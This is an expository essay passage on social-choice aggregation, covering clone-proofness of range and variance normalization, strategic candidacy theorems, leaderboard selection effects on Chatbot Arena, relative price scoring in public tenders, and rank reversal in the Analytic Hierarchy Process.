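Under variance normalization, the ranking of X and Y can depend on which option is copied. Suppose a fourth option, W, is added to Ann and Bob's menu. If both of them value W exactly as they value X, Y beats X by 2.39 to 2.22. If both value W exactly as they value Z, X beats Y by 2.58 to 2.35. Everyone's preferences over X, Y and Z are the same in both cases.

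According to Börgers and Choo, Dhillon and Mertens justify the condition in terms of the combinations of expected utilities that society can achieve. Each lottery over the options gives one such combination, with an expected utility for each person. Changing preferences over a redundant option in this way leaves the set of achievable combinations unchanged. If only that set matters for welfare, redundant options should make no difference. Someone who favours variance can reject that premise and hold that the number of good or bad options is also evidence of how much is at stake for a person. But then a duplicate must also count as evidence of the stakes, which is hard to defend.

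Börgers and Choo's proof shows why the condition leads to the range in particular. Suppose a person's range-normalized utilities for options a to e are 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. First c rises to 1, then a falls to 0.1, b falls to 0, e rises to 0.2 and d rises to 0.5. The person's favourite is now c instead of a, and the least liked option is b instead of e. Only one option moves at each step, while others stay at 0 and 1 to mark the ends of the scale.

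Under their version of the redundancy condition, such a step must not change the person's weight relative to anyone else's, provided that everyone else is indifferent between the moving option and the two at the ends. They also assume that the trade-off between two people doesn't depend on anybody else's preferences, so the result holds whatever the others prefer. Since small steps like these connect any set of preferences to any other, a person's weight on the 0-to-1 scale must be the same whatever that person prefers. Treating everyone alike then makes the weights equal, which gives relative utilitarianism.

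Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use a stronger condition that deals directly with changes to the menu. They call an option comparable if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the other options. The lottery can differ from person to person. A compromise that Ann and Bob both value at 0.9 is comparable to X, Y and Z, since 0.9 lies within both their ranges. It isn't redundant, because no lottery over X, Y and Z gives them both 0.9. Under range normalization, the compromise would win with 1.8 points, but X would still beat Y by 1.05 to 1.00.

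Peitler and Schlag require that removing comparable options never change how society ranks the rest. They also require society's preferences to be consistent, respect unanimity, treat people alike and ignore preferences about options off the menu. They prove that, with n people and at least 2n + 4 possible options, the only rule that meets all these conditions is the sum of utilities range-normalized over the menu. The proof depends on the broad notion of comparable options, since they show that a condition covering only redundant options would not single out this rule. Immunity to clones alone is therefore not enough to establish range normalization.

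### Near-copies under range normalization

Range normalization fails Tideman's original test, which depends only on rankings. In the previous section, P won Alice and Bob's vote on P, Q and R. Suppose we add Q′, a harsher version of Q that Alice rates at −10 and Bob at 9. Alice ranks Q and Q′ last and Bob ranks them first, so they are clones in Tideman's sense. But Q′ doubles Alice's range, just as option D did, and Q overtakes P. Tideman found a similar distinction in approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. Candidates whom every voter would rank as tied do no harm, but clones that voters can tell apart may split the vote.

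The copy's closeness in value to the original matters more than its place in the ranking. If a new option is within 0.01 of an existing one on everyone's 0-to-1 scale, no range grows by more than 1 per cent. That is too little to put Y ahead of X in Ann and Bob's vote, because Ann's range would have to grow by more than 5 per cent relative to Bob's.

Composition consistency is stricter than independence of clones because it also covers the choice between the clones. It requires that choosing from the whole menu give the same result as choosing the best set of clones first and then choosing within it. Suppose two people rate X′ at 1, X at 0.98 and Y at 0, while a third rates X at 1, X′ at 0.9 and Y at 0. With all three options on the menu, X beats X′ by 2.96 to 2.90. Removing Y, which everyone ranks last, makes X′ the winner by two votes to one, because range normalization turns into majority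 rule when only two options remain.

Even exact copies can be used to manipulate the outcome when options tie. If X and Y tie and the winner is drawn at random from the tied options, adding a second X raises the chance of getting X from 1/2 to 2/3. For approval voting, Tideman proposes drawing a voter at random, keeping only the tied options that this voter approves of, and repeating until no voter distinguishes among the options left. A similar procedure would work here, with each voter drawn keeping only the tied options they like best.

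### What counts as one option

Menus rarely list the same option twice, but many contain options that differ only in detail. Suppose X is a local tax of 2 per cent, Y is no new tax and Z is a parking charge. A clerk might list a single tax rate or twenty, from 2.00 to 2.19 per cent in steps of 0.01. If Ann and Bob hardly distinguish between the rates, listing all twenty gives almost exactly the results in the last column of the table above. Under variance normalization, the tax wins if the clerk lists one rate and loses if the clerk lists twenty. Near-copies can also arise unintentionally, for instance when a developer draws several answers to one question from the same AI model.

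Ann's and Bob's preferences don't determine whether the tax counts as one option or twenty. A defender of variance normalization can deal with this by giving each option a weight in the calculation of the mean and variance. If X has a weight of 1/3 and its copies share that third, adding copies leaves everyone's variance unchanged. This also works for unit-sum normalization. But someone has to decide which options share a weight and how large it is. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose taking the weights from a "fundamental prior", which assigns a probability to each set of options the decision-maker might face. Range normalization only requires deciding whether each option is on the list, and if an option falls within everyone's existing range, even that decision doesn't affect the weight given to anyone's preferences.

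One way to try to avoid weights is to count only options that people can tell apart. Marchant mentions such a scale in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*, as one of many that fit the same preferences. It runs from 0 to the number of distinct levels at which a person places the options. Exact copies have no effect, but near-copies have a large one, because a person gains influence by noticing a distinction that others don't care about. Ann and Bob each have three levels at first, so both scales run from 0 to 3 and X wins by 3.15 to 3.00. If Bob rates a tax of 2.01 per cent at 0.04 instead of 0.05 and Ann sees no difference, his scale runs from 0 to 4 while hers still ends at 3, and Y wins by 4.0 to 3.2.

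### The case for variance

Range normalization ignores how options are spread between the extremes. Someone who loves one option and dislikes nine therefore gets the same weight as someone whose ten utilities are spread evenly, and a single outlier can set the scale. Suppose Carol rates five options at 10 and four at 9, and a menu setter adds a tenth option that Carol rates at 0. Her range grows from 1 to 10, so her weight falls to a tenth of what it was. Under variance normalization it falls to 17 per cent of its old value, which is only slightly better.

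The difference grows on longer menus. If Carol values 50 options at 10 and 40 at 9, adding one option she values at 0 leaves her 45 per cent of her original weight under variance normalization, but still a tenth under range normalization. One bad option among ninety-one is weaker evidence about her preferences in general than one among ten, and only variance normalization takes account of that.

But the 90 options could be the original nine, each listed in ten almost identical versions. Carol would then face the same choice as before, and the additional protection would come entirely from the copies. A scale that ignores copies has to give her the same weight on both menus, so it can't treat an outlier as less important because it is rare. Unless weights are fixed in advance, a scale that treats rare outliers as less important has to count options, and a menu setter can change that count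 by adding copies.

Which weakness is worse depends on what the menu setter can do. To change the outcome under range normalization, they need an option that is extreme for one side and usually not for the other. Under variance or unit-sum normalization, a second version of an existing proposal can be enough, and a copy is easier to find and harder for the other participants to object to.

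## Candidates who enter or withdraw to change the result

When the options are people, they can change the set of options by deciding whether to stand. A candidate who expects to lose may still care which rival wins. *Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from France. In the 2017 presidential election, the centrist Bayrou withdrew and helped Macron reach the second round, while the green candidate Jadot withdrew in favour of the socialist Hamon, who did not reach it. In the 2024 legislative elections, according to the paper, strategic withdrawals kept more than 100 far-right candidates from winning seats.

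Economists call this strategic candidacy. They have studied it mostly for voting rules that use only rankings, but much of what they found also applies to normalized sums.

### The model and the theorem

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, consider a fixed list of at least three potential candidates. Every voter and every candidate ranks the whole list without ties, and all candidates rank themselves first. Each potential candidate decides whether to run, and then a voting procedure picks one winner from those who do. The procedure must pick a winner for every possible set of entrants, and its choice can depend only on how the voters rank those entrants.

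A procedure respects unanimity if an entrant whom every voter ranks above all the others wins. It is candidate stable if, when all the potential candidates run, none of them would prefer the result of withdrawing. Suppose for now that candidates don't vote. The theorem is that every procedure with both properties has a dictator, a voter whose favourite entrant wins whenever all the potential candidates run or all but one do. Under any procedure that respects unanimity but has no dictator, there are rankings for which a losing candidate can get a better result by withdrawing.

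Brill and Conitzer, in *Strategic Voting and Strategic Candidacy*, give an example with three parties under plurality voting. The left has three supporters, the centre two and the right four, and the left's supporters have the centre as their second choice. The right wins with 4 votes. If the left withdraws, its supporters vote for the centre, which wins by 5 to 4. The left prefers the centre to the right, so it gains by withdrawing.

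The theorem guarantees only that such a case exists for each procedure, and such cases are less common for some procedures than for others. A candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote is called the Condorcet winner, and some rules always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. Lang and colleagues show that under these rules, no candidate or group of candidates can gain by entering or withdrawing as long as the Condorcet winner runs. Candidates can gain this way only when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

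### Why the theorem holds

Arrow's theorem doesn't give this result directly, because it covers choices from every possible menu, including pairs, while candidate stability only compares the full list with lists that are one candidate shorter. *Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice* (Ehlers and Weymark, 2001) gives a shorter proof than the original, using Grether and Plott's version of Arrow's theorem.

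The proof starts by showing that under a candidate-stable procedure, a loser's withdrawal never changes the winner. If a loser's withdrawal changed the winner from x to y, it would also do so when the loser preferred y to x, because candidates' own rankings don't affect the vote, and such a loser would want to withdraw.

Ehlers and Weymark next show that y cannot win if every voter prefers x to y. If y did win and a third candidate, z, then withdrew, y would still win. Moving z to the bottom of every voter's ranking makes no difference to an election without z. If z then runs again, the winner must be y or z, because any other winner would also have won without z. Repeating this for each remaining candidate produces an election in which every voter ranks x first and somebody else wins, which contradicts unanimity. A similar argument covers elections with one candidate missing.

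Grether and Plott proved in 1982 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if society only ever chooses from menus above a certain size. The full list of candidates and the lists with one candidate removed form such a collection of menus. On these menus, a candidate-stable procedure that respects unanimity meets all of Arrow's conditions except the one that rules out a dictator, so it must have a dictator.

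### What changes when the rule adds up utilities

The theorem doesn't apply directly to range normalization, which uses the strength of people's preferences as well as their rankings. But a losing candidate can still gain by entering. Suppose five voters have the following utilities for three potential candidates.

| | Adams | Baker | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three voters | 10 | 8 | 0 |
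| Each of two voters | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If only Adams and Baker run, range normalization is the same as majority rule, and Adams wins by 3 to 2. If Clark enters, the range of the first three voters grows from 2 to 10, so their effective weight falls from 1/2 to 1/10, while the range of the other two voters stays the same. Baker now wins with 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 1 = 4.4 points, against 3 for Adams and 1 for Clark. Clark's entry changes the winner even though Clark finishes last, so Clark should run if Clark prefers Baker to Adams, and otherwise stay out.

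Clark changes the result in the same way that option D did for the menu setter earlier. A menu setter may have to justify adding an option that nobody wants, but a candidate usually has a right to stand. A dummy bid in a public tender can have a similar effect. Like any added option, a losing candidate can change the result under range normalization only if some voter likes them more or less than everyone else who is running.

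Suppose the voters score the candidates on a scale from 0 to 10 that stays the same whoever runs. Baker beats Adams by 44 to 30 with or without Clark. As with plain range voting, a loser's withdrawal never changes the winner, as long as voters don't rescale their own scores when the list changes. This rule respects unanimity and has no dictator. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses information that rankings lack, namely where a score lies on a fixed scale.

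Normalizing over all potential candidates, including those who don't run, also prevents Clark from changing the result by entering or withdrawing. Baker wins by 4.4 to 3 whether or not Clark runs. But if Clark isn't on the list of potential candidates, Adams wins.

Normalizing over the entrants alone cannot solve the problem. With only two entrants, a rule that treats the zero and unit of utility as arbitrary can use only who prefers whom. Suppose that under such a rule no loser could ever change the result by withdrawing, whatever the set of entrants. The winner would still win if the losers withdrew one by one until only one remained. Any loser could be the last one, so the winner would beat each of them in a two-way contest. Two-way contests would therefore determine every result, so the results would depend only on rankings. The rule would then be a voting procedure in Dutta and colleagues'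 sense, and by their theorem it would have a dictator if it respected unanimity.

This argument applies to variance and unit-sum normalization as well as range normalization. A rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator needs information from outside the set of entrants, such as a fixed scale or reference set, to prevent losing candidates from changing the result by entering or withdrawing.

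### Several winners, and candidates who vote

Elections often end in ties, and some fill several seats. Ehlers and Weymark extend their proof to procedures that choose a set of winners. They require that when a candidate withdraws, the remaining winners stay the same, unless the candidate was the only winner. They again find that there must be a dictator.

In *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures*, Eraslan and McLennan also let voters rank candidates as equal. According to Ehlers and Weymark, the procedures that remain are serial dictatorships, in which one voter narrows the candidates to their favourites, a second voter chooses among those if there are several, and so on.

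Lang and colleagues note that some rules for electing committees from approval ballots can be candidate stable without a dictator. An approval ballot is a fixed two-point scale if voters approve of the same people regardless of who else runs.

If candidates vote, as they often do in committees, unanimity needs a new definition, because no two of them share a first choice. Dutta and colleagues ignore each candidate's vote for themselves when checking whether voters agree. The theorem still holds under this definition if no loser's withdrawal may change the winner. In a draft with the same title, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (1998) show that the theorem can fail if the only requirement is that no candidate would want to withdraw. Their counterexample has three candidates and one outside voter. The outsider picks the winner when two candidates run, but when all three run, the outsider only decides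 the order in which the candidates vote on one another in pairs. According to Ehlers and Weymark, the 2001 article closes most of this gap. It proves that the weaker requirement is also impossible to meet under a further condition that many common procedures satisfy.

### Which candidates end up running

Candidates can usually affect the result by choosing whether to run. Lang and colleagues treat this choice as a game among the potential candidates and assume that voters are sincere. A set of entrants is stable, or in equilibrium, if no single candidate could get a result they prefer by entering or withdrawing.

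With three potential candidates, a stable set exists under any voting rule, including range normalization. But the winner in that set is not always the candidate who would have won if all three had run. Suppose five other voters have these utilities.

| | Adams | Baker | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two voters | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Each of two voters | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| One voter | 10 | 5 | 0 |

If all three run, Clark wins with 3.6 points, against 3 for Adams and 2.5 for Baker. If Adams prefers Baker to Clark, Adams withdraws, and Baker beats Clark by 3 to 2. This outcome is stable because Clark would win again if Adams re-entered. Clark would also lose a two-way vote with Adams, so Clark cannot win with any stable set of candidates. On a fixed scale, Clark would win by 36 to 30 and 25, and nobody would gain by withdrawing.

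With four or more candidates, Lang and colleagues' results cover only rules based on rankings. The table shows the largest number of candidates for which a stable set is guaranteed. The last column is for stable sets that elect the same winner as the full field. The number of voters is odd throughout.

| Rule | A stable set always exists | A stable set with the original winner always exists |
|---|---|---|
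| Plurality | Up to 3 candidates | Not even with 3 |
| Plurality with a runoff between the top two | Up to 3 | Up to 3 |
| Alternative vote | Up to 3 | Up to 3 |
| Borda count | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Maximin (the best result in one's worst two-way contest) | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Copeland (the most two-way contests won) | Any number | Any number |

Lang and colleagues found many of the failures by computer search. For plurality, they give an election with 13 voters and four potential candidates in which at least one of the four always has a reason to enter or withdraw, no matter which of them are running.

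For Copeland's rule, take the group made up of the winner of the full field, c, and every candidate who would lose a two-way vote to c. No one else in the group can change the result by leaving, because c beats them all. If an outsider enters, c wins as many contests as in the full field, and no one else wins more than they did there. Nobody had a higher score than c in the full field, and c won any tie, so c still wins and the outsider has no reason to enter.

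The guarantee for Copeland's rule has limits. In some elections, if everyone runs at first and candidates then enter or withdraw one at a time, each for their own benefit, they can never reach a stable set that elects the original winner. The guarantee also doesn't cover candidates who act as a group. For almost every common rule, there are three-candidate elections in which, whoever is running, some candidate or group gains by changing whether they run.

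Strategic candidacy can also elect someone whom every voter ranks below a candidate who stayed out. In an example from the 1998 draft, a committee votes on candidates in pairs and eliminates the loser each time. First c faces a, then the winner faces b, and the winner of that vote faces d if d runs. The three members rank the candidates c, d, a, b; d, a, b, c; and b, c, d, a, and they think ahead when they vote. If d stays out, a wins. If d runs, c wins, because c is the only candidate who can beat d. A d who prefers a to c will therefore stay out, and a wins even though all three members prefer d to a.

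Candidates' decisions can also improve the result. Brill and Conitzer study elections in which voters and candidates are placed on a left-right line and all prefer candidates nearer to them. If the number of voters is odd, a Condorcet winner always exists, but plurality voting may not elect that candidate. In the example with three parties, the centre is the Condorcet winner, but it loses if all three run and wins if the left withdraws.

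A single withdrawal may not be enough to change the result. Suppose five candidates, from left to right, have 11, 3, 3, 3 and 3 supporters. The leftmost wins, and no other candidate can change that by withdrawing alone. If the three on the right withdraw together, the second candidate, who is the Condorcet winner, wins by 12 to 11. Brill and Conitzer prove more generally that if voters are sincere and no group of candidates can gain by changing its decisions about whether to run, the Condorcet winner wins under any rule that always elects a candidate with a majority of first choices.

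Brill and Conitzer also drop the assumption that voters are sincere. Their result still holds if groups of voters can coordinate, but it can fail if each voter only considers changing their own vote. For example, three voters might favour the left, the centre and the right respectively, but all vote for the right whenever it runs. None of them can change the result alone, so the right wins even though two of the three prefer the centre to the right.

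### A leaderboard where entrants see their scores first

AI companies similarly decide which models to enter on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that LMArena now runs. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one.

The operator fits the scores to the pairwise votes with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one AI model beats another depends on the difference between their scores. Because the scores are not sums of normalized utilities, a new entrant can't stretch any user's scale.

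The list of entrants can still affect the ranking. If every pair of models has received the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model ranks them by total wins. Suppose there are 100 votes on each pair. Model A beats B by 55 to 45 and ties with C at 50 each, while B beats C by 70 to 30. B comes first with 115 wins, against 105 for A and 80 for C. Removing C and its votes puts A ahead of B. This can't happen if the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because A, which beats B, would then also do better than B against C.

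Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, document a simpler way for companies to benefit. They found that the operator let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs. They studied 2 million votes and 243 public models, with data up to April 2025.

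Candidates in Dutta and colleagues' model must predict the result before deciding whether to run, whereas a company that tests privately already knows its scores when it decides which to publish. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some are too high by luck, and the highest of several is more likely than the others to be too high.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect by entering two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score has a margin of error of about 20 points, so a difference this size is what one would expect from luck alone. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

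It is less clear how much a company gains by testing many versions. In one passage, the paper's simulations show a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. These figures can't both be right for the same set-up. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. That is a reason for caution about their criticism of the operator, but it doesn't affect the statistical argument.

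Entering more models also gives a company more data, because it can collect the questions that users ask them. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena examples in a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent, and its win rate on a test made from similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. A company can therefore benefit from entering a version that it never intends to publish.

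The operator also decides which models stay. Its December 2024 policy allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if there were newer models in the same series or better ones at the same price or less. The official list of retired models had 47 names, but Singh and colleagues found that the operator had effectively removed 205 of the 243 public models without notice, by almost never showing them to users. Of these, 64 per cent were open models, whose makers publish at least the trained model itself. Some of them did not meet the policy's conditions for retirement.

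Singh and colleagues recommend that the operator permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time, and list all the models it removes. A company could still compare versions on its own tests and enter only the best one, but the published score would come from votes users cast after that choice, so luck in the company's tests would not raise it.

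## Public tenders that score each price against the lowest bid

A public buyer that wants both a low price and good quality often gives each bid points for price and for quality, adds them up, and awards the contract to the bid with the highest total. The two criteria play the role that voters played in the previous sections. A panel of assessors usually gives the quality points. Many buyers use the following formula to turn prices into points.

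price score = (lowest price ÷ bidder's price) × points available for price

*Goldilocks and the three problems*, an article in Local Government Lawyer, reports that by far the most common practice among its author's clients is to combine this formula with a five-point scale for quality. Only the price scale then depends on which bids come in.

Suppose price and quality are worth up to 50 points each. Firm A bids 100 and earns 40 quality points, and firm B bids 120 and earns 47. A third firm, C, might bid 60 and earn no quality points.

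| | Price | Quality score | Price score without C | Total without C | Price score with C | Total with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 50.0 | **90.0** | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| B | 120 | 47 | 41.7 | 88.7 | 25.0 | **72.0** |
| C | 60 | 0 | – | – | 50.0 | 50.0 |

C finishes far behind but changes the winner from A to B. Its low price cuts the price scores of A and B by 40 per cent, so A's lead on price shrinks from 8.3 points to 5, which is less than B's 7-point lead on quality. The effective weight of price is proportional to the lowest bid. Any third bid below 84 puts B ahead of A, but a third bid with no quality points wins the contract only if its price is below 7.20. A third bid of 500 would not change A's or B's score, because the formula compares each price only with the lowest.

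*Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation* (Bowsher, 2015) gives an example with 60 points for price and 40 for quality. Firm A bids 400 and earns 38 quality points, B bids 350 and earns 32, and C bids 300 and earns 20. B wins with 83.4 points, ahead of A with 83 and C with 80. If D then bids 250 and earns 15 quality points, A wins with 75.5 points, D comes second with 75, and B drops to third with 74.9.

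### A second formula with the opposite effect

Dutch buyers also use a linear formula, which multiplies the available points by 2 − (the bid's price ÷ the lowest price). The cheapest bid again gets full points, but under this formula a new lowest bid widens the gaps between the other price scores, which helps the cheaper of two rivals. In the example, A would beat B by 90 to 87 without C and by 56.7 to 47 with it.

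Under the linear formula, a losing bid can reverse the result. Suppose A's quality score is 36 instead of 40. B then wins by 87 to 86, but if C bids 80 and scores no quality points, A wins by 73.5 to 72. Under the first formula, B would win with or without C. Whether a low losing bid favours quality or price therefore depends on the formula, and few buyers are likely to have considered this when choosing one.

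### How often one bid could decide a tender

Buyers who use these formulas often say that such reversals are only a theoretical problem. Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2021), in *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, tested this claim on 303 Dutch tenders, 252 of them from a central office that buys for six ministries. They define "rank reversal" as a change of winner caused by adding or removing a losing bid.

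For each of the 211 tenders with a suitable relative formula, the study calculated whether a fictional losing bid could have changed the winner, and at what price. Such a bid could have changed the winner in 14.2 per cent of the tenders with the lowest-price formula and 10.2 per cent of those with the linear one. In 75 of the 211, no reversal was possible because the winner had both the best price and the best quality.

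Reversal was possible in 19 per cent of the tenders without a minimum quality score and 8.1 per cent of those with one. A minimum disqualifies the cheapest, lowest-quality bids and leaves the remaining bids less room to differ on quality, so price counts for more. Reversal was also possible more often with four or more bids (17.5 per cent) than with two or three (10.5 per cent).

The figure of one in five is the share of tenders without a minimum in which a fictional losing bid, at a price chosen for the purpose, could have changed the result. On average, the fictional bids were 42 per cent below the lowest real price, and a buyer might well reject such a bid as abnormally low.

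Removing real bids gives a better idea of how often reversals happen by accident. When Schotanus and colleagues removed the cheapest bid from each tender, the winner changed in 2.4 per cent of cases. They report that Stilger, Siderius and van Raaij's earlier study of 38 formulas, *A comparative study of formulas for choosing the economically most advantageous tender* (2017), found rates from 1.3 to about 6.4 per cent for commonly used formulas.

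Schotanus and colleagues also simulated thousands of tenders. Without a minimum quality score, the reversal rate came close to 4 per cent when price carried 50 to 70 per cent of the points, and fell towards zero when either price or quality dominated. The rate rose from 2.1 per cent with three bids to 4.8 per cent with eight. Reversals almost disappeared when the standard deviation of prices was 5 per cent of the average price, and they were more than twice as common at 30 per cent as at 20 per cent.

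One contract in 40 is a low rate for any single buyer, but it matters for a formula used in thousands of tenders. The losing firm in such a case can also show that it would have won if an unrelated competitor had not bid.

### The Utrecht printer contract

In April 2011 the Dutch city of Utrecht invited bids to supply its printers for four years. Océ ranked first, Xerox second and Ricoh third. The city and Océ then disagreed about volume discounts, and the city declared Océ's bid invalid. When it recalculated the scores of the two remaining bids, Ricoh ranked above Xerox.

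The city's procurement lawyer, Jurriën Brombacher, attributed the change to relative scoring, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable. He compared it to a sports league in which a team withdraws mid-season. The points that other teams won against it disappear, which hurts the teams that beat it more than those that lost to it.

Xerox sued, and the lower court sided with the city. The judge held that an invalid bid cannot be used to rank valid ones, and that the tender documents had made it clear enough that recalculation was possible. If Océ's bid had been valid and only the negotiations had failed, the judge added, the original ranking would have stood and the city would have had to turn to Xerox, as Computable reported.

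In October 2012 the appeal court in Arnhem reversed the decision. It read the tender documents to mean that the original ranking would stand if the winner dropped out. It forbade the city to award the contract to Ricoh and told it to hold talks with Xerox. A city that wanted to recalculate should have said so in its documents, Computable reported. The city instead withdrew the tender, and Xerox sued again. According to Computable, the court in that case thought it most natural for the city to continue its existing contract with Ricoh while it prepared a new tender.

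The Utrecht case differs from the example above because the bid that disappeared was the winner's, but the cause was the same. The order of Xerox and Ricoh depended on whether a third bid was included.

The two rulings let different parties influence who wins. If the buyer recalculates the scores, its decision to exclude one firm can also determine which of the others wins, and the buyer makes that decision after seeing every price. If the buyer keeps the original scores, a bid that broke the rules still sets the scale for scoring the valid bids.

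The Dutch Supreme Court also decided against recalculation in a ruling of 9 May 2014, which the lawyer Anne Fischer discusses in a 2017 foreword to a volume of the procurement law series founded by van Wijngaarden. The tender documents in that case expressly stated that the buyer would turn to the second-placed bidder if the first dropped out, so the principle of transparency did not require new scores. Both higher courts thus relied on the documents' terms on withdrawal, and neither, as reported, condemned relative scoring itself.

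### Dummy bids

A bidder could also cause a reversal on purpose. In the first example, B could arrange for a friendly firm to bid 60 with a worthless proposal. That firm would finish 20 points behind A, so it would run little risk of having to carry out the contract at a loss. B would not need to know A's price exactly, because any dummy bid between 7.20 and 84 would work.

This reverses the usual pattern of bid rigging, in which accomplices bid higher than the firm meant to win. A buyer looking for suspiciously high losing bids would miss this kind of dummy bid, which looks like fierce competition. The strongest protection is for the buyer to apply a minimum quality score before determining the lowest price. Bowsher notes that the displaced firm might also argue that the cheap bid was abnormally low or failed a quality threshold.

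None of these studies documents a tender in which someone did this deliberately. Schotanus and colleagues mention bid rigging only as a possible consequence of relative scoring, citing Telgen and Schotanus (2010), *Supplier selection requires full transparency*. In *Achieving a sustainable and just society through public procurement*, the legal scholar Manunza (2018) notes that her research with Telgen on scoring methods did not cover the intentional use of those methods to manipulate results, and she recommends studying it in future work. Because these researchers did not look for dummy bids, the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that dummy bids are rare.

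A firm can also shift the scale with its own bid, without an accomplice. Schotanus and colleagues describe this for tenders in which the buyer scores several prices separately under the linear formula. Suppose a tender covers two items, each worth 25 points, and a rival charges 5 for each. A firm that charges 1 for the first item and 9.90 for the second gets 25 points for the first and 0.5 for the second. The rival gets 0 for the first, because the buyer counts the formula's negative result as zero, and 25 for the second. The firm wins by 25.5 to 25, although its total price is 9 per cent higher.

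### Publishing the reference price in advance

The buyer can fix this by replacing the lowest price in the formula with a figure it publishes before anyone bids. If that figure is 100 in the first example, A gets 90 points and B gets 88.7, whatever C does. Each bidder can also work out its own price score before submitting, which is impossible when the score depends on competitors' prices.

Official rules and advice on relative scoring differ. According to Schotanus and colleagues, Portugal prohibits it in public procurement, while South Africa requires it for price when a contract is awarded on several criteria. In Britain, the government's Digital Marketplace told buyers to divide the cheapest quote by each supplier's quote, according to SHMA's *Evaluating price in tenders*. Fischer reports that the Dutch procurement advice service PIANOo recommends against relative scoring because the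 loss of the best bid can strongly affect the outcome. The central buying office that supplied most of the Dutch data now uses relative methods only in exceptional cases, a change that Schotanus and colleagues attribute to their findings.

The main objection is that the buyer may choose a bad reference price. In the example, A wins if the reference price is above 84 and B wins if it is below 84, the same threshold that applied to the lowest bid. A buyer who publishes 80 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that B's 7 extra quality points are worth the extra 20 in price. The buyer is the right party to make that judgement, but one who knows the market well could also pick a figure that favours a particular bidder, such as a current supplier whose price and quality it already knows.

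European law limits this power. In the 2016 *TNS Dimarso* case, as Fischer explains, the EU Court of Justice held that a buyer may not, in principle, choose its evaluation method after opening the bids, because of the risk of favouritism. The court also held that the relative weight of the criteria must be clear from the start and stay the same throughout. Relative scoring fits badly with that requirement, because the formula is public from the beginning but the effective weight of price is unknown until the lowest bid is known.

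Bids outside the expected range cause a different problem. With a reference price of 100 and no upper limit on the score, a bid of 50 with no quality at all earns 100 points and beats A. If the buyer caps the score at 50 points, bidders have no reason to go below 100. A linear scale that stops at zero has a similar problem with high prices, because bidders lose no more points for raising their price past that point. A minimum quality score excludes the cheap bid with no quality, and a buyer can reject prices above a published maximum. Under any of these rules, a third bid cannot change the order of two others, provided their quality scores stay the same.

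Buyers who know little about market prices have the best case for relative scoring. They cannot easily say what a reasonable price is, and the bids are their best information. They could consult suppliers or look up earlier contracts before publishing a reference price, although a new kind of product may have no earlier contracts. Schotanus and colleagues allow relative scoring as an exception for these buyers, and for tenders in which price has a very low or very high weight.

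A buyer can also avoid a reference price by dividing each price by the bid's quality score and choosing the lowest result, one of the methods on Fischer's list. A costs 2.50 per quality point and B costs 2.55, so A stays ahead of B whatever C bids. This works for the same reason as multiplying utilities, and it also requires a meaningful zero. A bid with twice the quality points must be worth twice the price to the buyer, which is doubtful when the points come from a five-point scale.

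Even with a published price scale, a bid's quality score can depend on the other bids. Fischer observes that assessors who are supposed to judge each bid on its own merits cannot in practice ignore the others they have seen. A very poor proposal from C might make A's look better than it would have alone.

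## Scoring against the best option: the dispute over the Analytic Hierarchy Process

The lowest-price formula in public tenders scores every price against the best one. In the 1980s decision analysts proposed the same kind of scale to fix a fault in the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, count the AHP among the most widely used methods for decisions with several criteria. One of their examples is a NASA exercise in which astronauts ranked 20 features of a planned space station in lunar orbit.

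A user of the AHP compares the options two at a time on each criterion, on a scale from 1 (equally preferred) to 9 (extremely preferred). The method turns these comparisons into scores whose ratios match the answers as closely as possible. The original form, which Saaty calls the distributive mode, then divides the scores on each criterion by their sum. This is unit-sum normalization applied to criteria instead of people. The user also compares the criteria to get their weights, and an option's total is the weighted sum of its scores.

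### Belton and Gear's example

Belton and Gear showed in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (1983) that copying an option can change the ranking of the others. Their example has three options and three equally weighted criteria, with perfectly consistent comparisons that give these ratios.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 |
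| B | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The columns add up to 11, 11 and 18. B's total is one third of (9/11 + 1/11 + 9/18), or 0.47, and A's is 0.45. Adding D, an exact copy of B, changes the column sums to 20, 12 and 27. A then leads with 0.37, against 0.29 each for B and D.

Adding D nearly doubles the sum on the first criterion, where B is strong, but barely changes the sum on the second, where A is strong. A point on the first criterion therefore loses 45 per cent of its effective weight, while a point on the second loses only 8 per cent. This is the same vote-splitting that unit-sum scaling produced among voters, but with criteria instead of voters.

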